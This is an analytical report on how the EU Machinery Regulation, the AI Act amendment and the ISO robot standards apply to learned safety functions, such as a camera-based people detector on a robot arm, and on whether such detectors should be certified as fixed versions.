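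Some manufacturers will already hold a type-examination certificate under the old directive. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) state that these certificates remain valid until they expire, but that they do not exempt a machine from new requirements. The manufacturer can ask a notified body for a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both. The arm's brakes and wiring would then not need a second examination.

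Standards will give the manufacturer little help with the learned part. The Commission told the same meeting that it was reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the new Regulation, and that it would restrict their legal effect where they did not cover new requirements such as those on AI. In January 2025 it had already asked for new standards on AI-powered safety features. But according to the minutes of an earlier meeting (European Commission, 2025), the new standards are to build on those for the AI Act, which are late.

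Article 20(10), which the amendment added to the Machinery Regulation, is meant to bridge this gap. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a high-risk system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the essential requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption may be of very little use in February 2027. The amendment's recitals cite delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so manufacturers may have no standards to follow. It is also unclear which requirements the presumption would cover at that date, because Annex III does not yet contain any that mention high-risk AI systems. The presumption could be read generously to cover the existing rules on self-evolving behaviour, or strictly, so that it has no effect until the Commission adds the new requirements. Under either reading, a detector in Part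 A must still be assessed by a notified body.

By September 2028 the manufacturer should also have to meet the added requirements, and the notified body should check that it does. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's duties will not apply to machinery again, and the manufacturer could lawfully sell the arm under the same rules as one sold in February 2027.

Moving machinery out of Section A could make the law stricter for designs already on sale. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may keep selling identical units without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Had machinery stayed in Section A, a manufacturer could have sold a single arm in July 2028 and thousands of copies afterwards under the old rules. Product laws such as the Machinery Regulation,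 however, normally apply to each unit when it goes on the market. Unless the Commission includes a similar exemption in its delegated act, every arm sold in September 2028 would have to comply, even if its design was older.

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the delegated act by early December 2026. Its expert group on machinery had tentatively scheduled a meeting for 22 October, the first since the amendment entered into force. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the act. Parliament and Council then have two months to object, and either can extend this period by another two. If one of them used all four months, the Commission would have to send them the act by about the beginning of April 2028. Sending it that late would give manufacturers very little time to prepare. Most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed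 estimated that complying with a single technical standard takes about twelve months, which suggests that the final wording would need to be available by the summer of 2027.

### Did the amendment end duplication?

In its press release *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industries, welcomed the agreement in May. It said manufacturers would "no longer face double conformity assessment", which would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. EUROGIP's explainer also describes the benefit as avoiding a separate assessment under the AI Act.

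The claim about double assessment is hard to reconcile with Article 43(3), which had already put the AI Act's requirements into the assessment under the Machinery Regulation. There was some duplication elsewhere. A manufacturer would have had to read two laws with overlapping rules on risk management, documentation and logs, and different definitions of a substantial modification. Notified bodies would have needed designation under both laws. Businesses that met UK officials at round tables named the complexity of complying with several regimes as their main concern. The amendment reduces that complexity, partly by leaving the AI requirements unwritten for now.

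The €600,000 figure has weaker support. It appeared in a March 2026 joint letter led by DIGITALEUROPE and signed by more than fifty associations. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cited a Commission estimate that a smaller company developing a high-risk AI system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. It then put the initial cost at €600,000 once certification and staff were included. In a footnote, DIGITALEUROPE attributes the higher figure to Kilian and colleagues and says it reflects about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10 to 20 percent of management's time.

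The footnote gives no total for these items. The two given in euros come to roughly €300,000. If 10 to 20 percent of management time made up the other €300,000, the company's managers would have to cost between €1.5 million and €3 million a year, which is implausible for a small firm. The footnote also describes the items as costs that the Commission's estimate did not fully capture. If DIGITALEUROPE added them to the €319,000, the total would be about €620,000, close to the published figure, but might count some costs twice.

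The items also come from different companies. AI providers interviewed by Kilian and colleagues expected to spend about €100,000 a year on staff, which the researchers called a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than twenty employees. The certification estimate came from a medical technology company. These were forecasts by individual firms, made before the standards existed, and none was specifically about a machine. The interviews are reasonable evidence that small companies expected the Act to be expensive, but they cannot establish what a typical machinery manufacturer would pay.

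The most serious problem is that the press release calls the costs "duplicative", when the companies interviewed were estimating the total cost of complying with the AI Act. A cost is duplicated when a manufacturer pays twice for the same work, such as writing two risk assessments where one would do. Testing the detector on people who kneel is not duplicated work if the Machinery Regulation does not otherwise require it. Much of that cost should also return in 2028, because the Commission must carry the relevant requirements across. The figure has nevertheless spread. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the immediate cost to a company of fifty workers at €320,000 to €600,000 if its AI tool fell under Annex I.

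### Did workers lose two years of protection?

Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue that the amendment leaves workers in an uncertain position until August 2028. They say that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to safety components in machinery and that the Machinery Regulation contains nothing equivalent.

Workers lose at most one year, not two, because the obligations had never applied to machinery and would have started in August 2027 under the original timetable. That loss comes from the general postponement, which also covers products that stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the move to Section B adds no further delay.

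The claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations is partly right. Ståhl and Romani list data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management as subjects of the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation has no rules on bias, little on data and only an optional procedure for quality management, but it does require protection against corruption of software and data. It also has rules on self-evolving behaviour, which Ståhl and Romani do not count as equivalent. In an earlier paper opposing a delay in outside assessment, the ETUC itself called the Regulation clear and said its requirements for machines with such behaviour were sufficiently set out. That paper was mainly about Annex I, so the two positions differ in emphasis but do not strictly contradict each other.

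The text supports the unions on two other points. They argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee, and Article 20(10) does not oblige anyone to follow the AI Act's standards. A manufacturer that ignores them loses only the presumption of conformity. The unions also argue that the AI Act already had ways of preventing duplication. Recital 37 of the amendment supports this by listing three articles that let manufacturers integrate AI risks into their existing procedures, and it describes the Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". Yet recital 42 justifies the removal of machinery on the ground that the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

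Lawmakers also had a milder option for machinery. For the laws that remain in Section A, the amendment lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties where the product law protects people equally well, and requires it to adopt the necessary delegated acts by August 2027. Under that option, any duty the Commission failed to deal with would have stayed in force, whereas under the current law it would not apply to machinery. This seems a better argument for the unions than the one about two years, because the risk of missing duties does not end in August 2028.

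The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk conditions at present, and more to do so over time. Its memorandum also notes an effect in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation applies under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trade arrangement, but the AI Act so far does not. The delegated act will therefore apply requirements derived from the AI Act to machines there.

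Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, will not return for machinery even if the Commission adopts its delegated act early and copies every provision on its list. The article requires employers to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and inform workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace. It is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery or those that the delegated act must reflect. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation would also be a poor place for it, because that annex governs how manufacturers design machines. General workplace safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology. But people who work beside the machine would also have had a specific right to be told that a high-risk AI system is in use, and the amendment removed that right without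 replacing it.

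## What the robot standards require, and what they leave out

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains no distances, speeds or stopping times for robots. Engineers get these from two international standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for robots that help people outside factories. Both cover brakes, control circuits and collisions in detail, but they are much less useful to a manufacturer whose protective device learned its task from examples.

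### The robot maker and the integrator

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The standard has two parts because two companies usually share the work.

Part 1 is for the company that builds the robot. It "addresses the robot as an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), because a bare arm has no gripper or task, and nobody yet knows who will stand next to it. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that adds a gripper, sensors and protective devices to make the arm a working installation. It covers the integration, commissioning, operation, maintenance and decommissioning of robots in industrial settings (ISO, 2025).

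European law divides the work in much the same way. A company that sells a bare robot as partly completed machinery supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, but does not affix the CE marking. The integrator becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and has to show that the machine conforms. If the maker of the example arm had bought the arm from a robot company and added the camera detector itself, it would be responsible for the detector, and the robot company might never learn that the arm depended on it.

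### Safety functions and people nearby

The previous edition, from 2011, required performance level d for safety-related control functions almost across the board. It also required a structure known as category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function. Engineers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other. The new edition has largely abandoned the blanket rule, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee. An annex to Part 2 now lists nearly every conceivable safety function of a robot installation and gives each a default performance level. Four of them are:

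| Safety function | When required | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | c |
| Protective stop, which the protective devices trigger | Always | d |
| Enabling function, a switch that somebody must hold for the robot to move | Under certain conditions | d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres per second | Always | d |

An integrator may depart from a default level only after a more extensive risk assessment with more documentation. Part 1 also introduces a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and mostly need only level b. Nearly all industrial robots, including an arm that lifts castings, belong in the other class.

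The arm's detector triggers the protective stop, so its default level is d. Two channels would protect the arm against a broken camera or processor, but much less against a mistake by the model, because two processors running the same model on the same image will miss the same worker.

Part 2 has also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work beside people. IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within force and pressure limits that distinguish between clamping a hand and pushing an upper arm aside. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone gets too close.

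Many robots without fences rely on power and force limiting and may not need to detect people. The example arm could hardly use this method, because a casting is heavy and its edges concentrate the force on a small area of skin. The designer therefore chose speed and separation monitoring, which depends entirely on detecting where people are.

### The protective separation distance

The central quantity in this method is the protective separation distance. It is the smallest gap between a person and the robot at which the robot can still stop before they meet, if both keep moving towards each other. ISO/TS 15066 gave the formula in 2016:

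$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table applies it to the example arm. The arm moves at 1 metre per second. The camera, detector and controller together take 0.15 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. These values are invented but plausible. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, and is the usual assumption when nothing measures how fast the person is moving.

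| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.3) | 0.72 |
| $S_r$ | Distance the arm covers before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| $S_s$ | Distance the arm covers while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach ahead of the body before the sensor registers it | Allowance for an outstretched arm | 0.85 |
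| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | Assumed | 0.10 |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the measured position of the robot | Assumed | 0.03 |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 2.00 |

The arm therefore has to begin braking when somebody is two metres away. An integrator can use this worst-case distance all the time, or let the controller recalculate it as the speed changes so that the arm can keep working slowly with people nearby. At 0.25 metres per second, the limit for reduced speed, the arm needs only 0.075 seconds to stop and the distance falls to about 1.39 metres. Most of that is the allowance for a person's outstretched arm.

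### When the detector is late or misses somebody

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance, because the person moves 16 centimetres in that time and the arm moves 10. Suppose the camera takes thirty images a second, and the detector misses a worker in a grey coat in fifteen consecutive images before detecting him. In that half second the gap shrinks from 2 metres to 0.7. The system then takes its usual 0.15 seconds to react, and the arm has braked for only about 0.13 seconds when it hits him, still moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second. If he had been holding a hand out in front of him, the arm would have hit it at full speed.

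A shorter delay might do no harm. The allowances for reach and measuring error add up to 0.98 metres, and somebody who walks with his arms at his sides uses hardly any of that. The robot arm would still stop before touching him if the detector were about 0.38 seconds late. This margin protects the worker, but it also means that a factory could run for months with a detector that often reacts late without a collision to reveal the problem.

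The distance formula accounts for the system's reaction time and measurement precision, but not for the chance that the detector never registers the worker, in which case no distance is large enough. With a conventional sensor, engineers deal with that chance separately. Manufacturers test laser scanners under the IEC 61496 standards with a very dark test object of a set width, which the scanner must register throughout its protective field. An engineer can then reasonably expect the scanner to register a leg in dark trousers. There is no comparable test object for a trained detector, which may respond to posture, clothing and background in ways that nobody has listed.

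The calculation can also become outdated when a different part of the machine learns. Suppose the model that controls the arm's movements learns to swing castings at 1.5 metres per second. At the same deceleration, the arm needs 0.45 seconds to stop, and the protective separation distance rises to 2.5 metres. An arm that still begins to brake at two metres starts half a metre too late. A controller that recalculates the distance from the measured speed would correct for this, but not for a detector that had become slower or less reliable, because its calculation uses a fixed reaction time.

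### ISO 13482 and robots outside the factory

The 2014 standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and describes three kinds: mobile servant robots, which might fetch a drink; physical assistant robots, such as a powered frame that supports a weak leg; and person carriers. The hazards it covers include batteries, sharp edges, instability, collisions, navigation errors and people who fail to notice the robot. In a later guide, ISO (2019) considered how to apply the standard to all service robots.

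One clause of the 2014 edition requires the manufacturer to design the robot so that incorrect autonomous decisions do not cause an unacceptable risk of harm. The manufacturer can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. For example, if a robot fetches water from a cupboard that also contains drain cleaner, the manufacturer could add a second kind of sensor and have the robot ask for confirmation when it is unsure, or it could prevent the robot from taking anything out of that cupboard. The second option makes the robot less useful to its owner but is far easier to verify.

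This clause covers learned models because it applies to any autonomous decision, however the robot makes it. But it sets no acceptable error rate and no method for measuring one, so the manufacturer has to decide in its own risk assessment what counts as unacceptable. On this point, the clause gives the manufacturer little more guidance than the Machinery Regulation does.

ISO had not published the revision by mid-June 2026, when it listed the document as a final draft in the approval phase that would replace the 2014 edition. Intertek's webinar page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". ISO may have published the revision in the second half of the year, or Intertek may have named the edition in advance.

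The final draft has a new title and a wider scope. It covers service robots for personal, professional and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. It sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. CEN's *Robotics* (2024), an entry for an earlier draft of the European version, says that the document has no requirements for carrying people or for robots in road traffic. If the final text keeps that exclusion, makers of person carriers will lose a standard written partly for them.

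The boundary between the two robot standards depends on location. A planned ISO standard on requirements common to both kinds of robot defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public cannot enter or can enter only with restrictions. An arm that loads bread onto trays in a closed bakery would count as industrial, while an identical arm in the middle of a shop probably would not. The planned standard was still a working draft in April 2026.

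### What the standards omit about learning

Neither robot standard appears to have requirements specific to machine learning. IBF Solutions describes the important changes to ISO 10218, including those on grippers, mechanical strength, restart functions and cybersecurity, and none concerns trained models. The scope of the ISO 13482 revision does not mention trained models either. Intertek says its webinar will cover the influence of AI on the safety of service robots, but that is weak evidence that the new edition contains a specific rule on AI.

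The general requirements still apply, so a learned detector that triggers the protective stop needs performance level d by default, like a laser scanner in the same role. But these requirements do not specify how many test images the integrator needs, how many people the detector may miss, or which postures and clothes the images should include.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers operation and maintenance, which includes work done after commissioning, such as replacing a camera. A manufacturer update is harder to classify, because the arm, camera and wiring stay the same and only the detector's errors change. The published descriptions of both standards contain no rule on what to retest after such an update or during on-site learning.

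### ISO/TR 22100-5 and the work on functional safety

ISO first addressed machine learning in machinery in 2021, with the technical report ISO/TR 22100-5. The report explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery. Like all ISO technical reports, it contains no requirements.

The report covers only machine learning that acts within specified limits. It excludes systems designed to go beyond such limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. The maker of the arm could use the report for a model that learns better grips inside a fixed area, but would find no guidance in it on the detector.

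ISO 12100 is under revision. At the European Commission's expert meeting in April 2026, France argued that the new draft would allow alternatives where fixed and interlocking guards are impractical, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires physical barriers. This objection could affect any robot without a fence. Others replied that guards should not be the only way to comply. The participants broadly agreed that the draft needed to align better with the Regulation.

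In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can assess it. For class I, the existing functional safety standards are enough. For class II they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and additional methods to demonstrate them. For class III, nobody has yet identified a satisfactory set of properties and methods.

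A separate scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | The detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A model that only reports dirt on the camera lens |
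| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions | A program that helps engineers write the stopping software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A movement model that can increase the arm's speed |
| D | Outside the safety function and, because of adequate separation, unable to affect it | The same movement model behind a fixed speed limit |

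Together, the two scales separate how well engineers understand a model from how much depends on it. A fixed detector is probably class II at level A1, since developers can at least test it thoroughly before sale. A detector that learns on site would be closer to class III at the same level, which is the worst combination. The movement model may be no easier to understand than the detector, but a speed limit that it cannot override would move it from level C to level D. The Machinery Regulation's rule on notified bodies does not distinguish between C and D.

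The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this analysis into requirements. Its three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application, were still drafts in 2025. They may have been published since, but publication alone would not give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity in Europe, because a technical specification is not a harmonised standard.

### The Commission's request for new standards

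On 20 January 2025, about two weeks before the new ISO 10218 came out, the European Commission requested standards on the missing subject, self-evolving behaviour. It asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, to write new standards for machines with such behaviour and revise the existing ones (*Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025). In a separate entry on robotics, the Commission asks for "provisions for safety functions governed by fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

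The priority work was due by 20 January 2026, and follow-up standards are due by 20 January 2034. The request, M/605, expires on 20 January 2035, according to *Mandate M/605 (Standards for Machinery Regulation)* (2026), a notice from the Italian technical publisher Certifico. EUROGIP still found no harmonised standards on AI in August 2026, so the first deadline seems to have passed without a usable result on learned safety functions. Work on protecting software from corruption is further along. CEN and CENELEC completed the public inquiry on a draft standard, EN 50742, in February 2026 and aimed to publish it in October.

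Under the request, a harmonised standard must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, which hardly exists for safety functions that learn on site. The standard also must not define legally relevant terms that the Machinery Regulation leaves undefined, so the committees cannot settle whether a fixed model has "self-evolving behaviour", even though they have to write standards for machines that have it. An editorial group with a subgroup on AI is drafting an official guide to the Regulation, but the guide will not be binding.

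The request also bars standards from making conformity depend on management systems or staff competence. This makes sense for a steel guard, which an inspector can measure without knowing how the factory was run. But for a trained detector, much of the evidence concerns how the developer collected images, labelled them and tracked versions. The committees will have to express this evidence as technical properties of the product or its test data.

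Under a general requirement, standards must aim for equal performance across the Union's population, regardless of gender, age or height, and must use recent representative data, including for testing. They should also use ranges rather than averages where possible. This could help with the detector's test data, because it would mean testing on very short and very tall workers as well as on a typical adult walking upright.

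Perlo and colleagues recommended industry-led standards partly because such standards can provide clarity until slower legislation is passed. In this case the legislation came first, and if the next revision of ISO 10218 takes as long as the last one, it will appear in about 2033, shortly before the Commission's second deadline.

### Citation in the Official Journal

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the presumption of conformity to both parts of the new ISO 10218 and to ISO 13855 when the Official Journal published their references on 7 September 2026. Citation had been uncertain during the nineteen-month wait. IBF Solutions mentions an unresolved copyright issue after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on access to harmonised standards, which organisations such as ISO sell.

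However, the decision cites these standards only under the old Machinery Directive, and it repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. The presumption of conformity for the new ISO 10218 will therefore last 135 days. The decision does not add a new edition of ISO 13482, and any presumption based on the 2014 edition under the Directive ends that same day.

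The Commission does not appear to have cited either robot standard under the new Regulation by early December 2026, although it told its expert group in April that the first decision under the Regulation was a priority. CEN and CENELEC were introducing a template that requires every standard to list all the essential requirements, so manufacturers should be able to see any gap on AI rather than infer it. The Commission may well cite ISO 10218 before or soon after 20 January, though probably with a restriction on AI.

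Suppose it has not done so by then, and a manufacturer sells one arm on 19 January and an identical one two days later. The manufacturer can rely on ISO 10218 for the brakes and stopping functions of the first arm. It may follow the same standard for the second, but must explain in the technical file how doing so satisfies Annex III. That takes time, though most of the calculations and measurements will be the same. The lack of a citation does not in itself require outside assessment, because industrial robots as such are not on the Annex I list.

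The consequences are greater for a company that sells a people detector as a separate protective device. Even if the device has no self-evolving behaviour and so belongs in Part B, the company needs a notified body while no harmonised standards under the Regulation fully cover the device. If the detector was built with machine learning, the company and the assessor will also have to set their own criteria for how many people it may miss.

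## The case for certifying one fixed version

Until a standard sets how many people a detector may miss, a notified body can only judge the particular detector that the manufacturer submits. Some assessors therefore conclude that a certificate should describe one identifiable thing, so the detector must stop learning before it is sold and every later version needs its own assessment.

Suppose an assessor shows the robot arm's detector 10,000 images of workers, and it misses four. That result applies only to the parameters tested. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, or the arm retrains it overnight, the result no longer applies to the software the arm is running. Someone then has to repeat the test, but a detector that learns every night will have changed again before the assessor finishes writing up the new result.

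Researchers who work on updating models describe the same difficulty. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that keep learning after release, says the main drawback of such learning is "loss of certification" rather than computing time, because test reports and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of model parameters. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) warns that even benign updates can have severe side effects, such as making a model forget what it had learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the results of a robot's actions, states that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update."

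A fixed version also makes accidents easier to investigate. If the arm hits somebody and has saved the camera image, an investigator can load the same file, feed it the same image and reproduce the mistake. Most manufacturers would have to change little, because Intertek says the vast majority of AI systems in use already run with fixed parameters.

### Who holds this view

Haase and Steimers (2021) made this case most plainly in *Die Sicherheit hängt davon ab, wie künstliche Intelligenz gestaltet ist*. Both belonged to the AI project group of DGUV Test, the testing and certification system of the German accident insurers. Steimers said that models that keep changing by themselves in use are systems "we cannot test and certify", because a tester cannot know how the model will behave after the test. Certification was possible only if training ended during development, and a person had to check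 the system after every later change. Neither man opposed using AI in safety, and Haase expected a learned system that recognises a hand and stops a saw to prevent many accidents, even though it would not work every time.

The organisation's written principles are less strict. DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021) rules out only continuously learning systems that have a dangerous influence on safety functions. For other uses, it recommends weighing benefits against risks case by case, and warns that a system that learns continuously needs continuous verification, which is very difficult.

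The case for certifying one fixed version comes mainly from the people who would have to sign the certificates, because machine makers do not appear to have argued publicly for locking their models. Four European associations, which IBF Solutions identifies as CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM, signed the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They wanted the outside assessment of learned safety systems to start no earlier than 24 months after official guidance had settled which products it covers, but they took no position on when learning should stop. Gorenflos López (2025) also took no position on this in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk on behalf of the German machine makers' association VDMA.

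### EU type-examination

The Machinery Regulation's EU type-examination fits this view closely. Annex VII to the European Union's text sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer applies to one notified body of its choice. It submits the technical documentation and gives access to a specimen that represents the planned production.
2. The notified body examines the documentation to judge whether the design is adequate, and checks that the specimen matches it.
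3. The notified body carries out tests or commissions them. If the manufacturer followed harmonised standards, the tests show whether it applied them correctly. If it did not, they show whether its own solutions meet the essential requirements. A learned detector currently falls under the second case.
4. The notified body records its work in an evaluation report, which generally stays confidential unless the manufacturer agrees to release it.
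5. If the type meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons.

The certificate identifies the product by its type number, lists the standards and other specifications the manufacturer applied, and records any conditions. The manufacturer then builds copies and declares that each one matches the type. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the certificate would cover only the arm's detector, so a new version of the detector would not reopen the assessment of the brakes.

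A fixed model suits this procedure better than most mechanical parts do, because copies of a file are identical, while even welds from the same production line differ slightly. The manufacturer can prove that two copies match with a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if even one parameter does. If the certificate recorded the hash, an inspector could check within minutes whether an arm was still running the detector that the notified body had examined. Annex VII requires only the type number, so a notified body would have to add the hash on its own initiative.

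A certificate is valid for at most five years. The period runs from the date of issue, even for certificates issued before the Regulation applies, so one dated 20 July 2026 can be used for at most four and a half years. To renew it, the manufacturer must apply between twelve and six months before it expires. If neither the type nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. In machine learning the state of the art changes quickly, so even a manufacturer that never changes its detector may not qualify for this simplified renewal.

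The manufacturer must tell the notified body about modifications to the approved type that may affect its conformity. These need additional approval, in the form of an addition to the original certificate, and the notified body repeats only the tests that the change makes necessary. The law is milder here than the strict view, since it does not treat every new version as a new product.

However, the difference may be small for a retrained detector. If a manufacturer replaces a steel bracket, an engineer can work out which loads change and which calculations still hold. Retraining can alter any of the detector's parameters, so the notified body would have reason to repeat all the detection tests. A manufacturer that released four versions a year would need up to twenty additions over the life of one certificate.

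The manufacturer can avoid this by choosing full quality assurance, under which the notified body approves the company's quality system and checks it through audits and unannounced visits. The company must report intended changes to that system, but Annex IX does not require it to report each change to a product. A supporter of fixed versions could reasonably object that the notified body might then never examine the detector in use.

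### The precedent of medical devices

Regulators of medical devices faced the question earlier. Drawing on their own experience in the industry, Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu reported in *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) that EU regulators largely favoured locking, promoting systems that learn during development but have that ability switched off in use. Granlund and colleagues regretted this because they thought it severely limited the benefits of machine learning.

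Two years later the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Germany's notified bodies for medical devices considered "dynamic AI", which keeps learning in the field, in principle not certifiable. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* (2023) said such systems were "not ruled out", but required a notified body to approve every update that changed performance and safety. It added that changing a neural network's parameters in use will in most cases change its performance. If this rule applied to a thousand robot arms that each learned every night, it could require 365,000 approvals a year.

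By November 2024 the notified bodies had set out an exception. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a joint questionnaire from their European and German associations, Team-NB and IG-NB, still classed devices that learn in the field as not "certifiable" unless the manufacturer took measures to keep their operation safe and within the scope of the original validation. The phrase "in principle" may always have allowed for such cases, so the change could be smaller than it looks. Attention has since moved further towards the period after sale. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the international regulators' forum IMDRF, includes chapters on monitoring and real-world performance.

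This history is good evidence that a market can function when assessors certify locked models. According to VDE's *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, the AI devices admitted in Europe and the United States had generally been static. But the history is not evidence that locking made patients safer, because none of these sources compares harm from locked devices with harm from learning ones. The case for locking may even be stronger for the arm than for many medical devices. A radiologist can check the scan and disagree with the software, whereas a worker the detector has missed may have a fraction of a second to step aside.

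### A fixed detector in a changing factory

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) criticises certification that relies only on a snapshot from before deployment, partly because changes in the surroundings can invalidate the evidence even if the machine stays the same. For example, the arm may stop whenever the detector's score for "person" exceeds a threshold that engineers chose using test images. New lamps may shift those scores. The arm may still be safe, but the tests used to choose the threshold are no longer evidence that it is.

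Supporters of fixed versions have largely conceded this. DGUV Test's tenth principle requires manufacturers to collect and regularly review information from the field, because a workplace can change and no analysis before sale will foresee every situation. Steimers compared this with how authorities monitor new medicines. If the detector gets worse, the cause is also easier to find with a fixed model, because the manufacturer can rule out changed parameters and check the lamps, lens and clothing.

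This is a good reply, but it relies on something other than the certificate. A notified body could attach conditions, such as a minimum light level, but the employer who orders dark overalls may never have read them. The simplified renewal does not solve this problem either, because the manufacturer confirms that the product and the state of the art are unchanged but does not have to report how the detector has performed in its customers' factories.

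A fixed model can still be very hard to assess, as KAN (2021) pointed out. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, explained that such systems are deterministic at their core, but that tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect their decisions, which rules out a rigorous safety proof by conventional methods. Locking the model lets an assessor repeat a test and get the same answer, but they still have to decide whether the test was good enough.

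### Repairs that have to wait

The disadvantage of locking is greatest when the manufacturer already knows about a fault. Suppose 500 arms are in use, twenty people with boxes approach each one every day, and the detector misses one in a thousand of them, or ten a day. If the notified body takes ninety days to approve a corrected version, the old one will miss another 900 people. Most of them will probably come to no harm, but the manufacturer could have prevented many of these misses.

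The usual answer is that a hurried repair can do more damage than the fault, because the manufacturer can install it on all 500 arms in one night. While it waits for approval, the manufacturer can protect people without a new model by telling customers to run the arm at reduced speed or put up a temporary fence. The factory then loses some output, which seems reasonable to me for a few weeks but is harder to defend if approval takes most of a year.

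Manufacturers can fix some security faults without changing the model. If the weakness is in the operating system, the manufacturer can repair it, run the unchanged detector on stored images and check that every output is the same as before. Granlund and colleagues describe medical guidance, already in use in 2021, under which corrections of logic errors that posed no safety risk did not count as substantial changes. But some attacks exploit the model itself. If a pattern printed on a jacket makes the detector miss the wearer, the manufacturer may have to retrain the detector, and the new version then needs the full set of tests.

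Nobody seems to have published figures on how much time or money it takes to reassess a new version of a learned safety system. The certification estimate of more than €200,000 from Kilian and colleagues' interviews was for complying with the AI Act, not for approving an update. Granlund and colleagues wrote only that, in their experience, notified bodies often could not work quickly enough for continuous maintenance. The only deadline Annex VII sets for completing a review is the certificate's expiry date.

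It is hard to say how much the delay matters without figures, but a manufacturer that pays for each approval will probably combine its improvements into one or two releases a year, and may leave a minor weakness unfixed. Partial reassessment would reduce the cost. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets its agreed interface with the rest of the system. This could work for a new camera driver, but it would help less with a retrained detector, which can accept the same images and send the same signals as the old one but fail to detect different people.

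### What this means for the three arms

This view best fits the arm with a fixed detector, because the evidence still applies to the software in use, though perhaps not to the factory where the arm works. It is disputed whether locking the detector also takes it out of the "self-evolving" category. If it does, the law would not require a notified body to examine it.

Under the strict view, the arm with manufacturer updates would need a new approval for the version retrained on people with boxes before the manufacturer installed it eight months after the sale. This goes further than the law. Annex VII governs changes to the approved type, and a planned update to arms already in use may not count as a substantial modification. Supporters would want the assessment anyway, because a worker faces the same risk from an updated arm as from a new one with the same detector.

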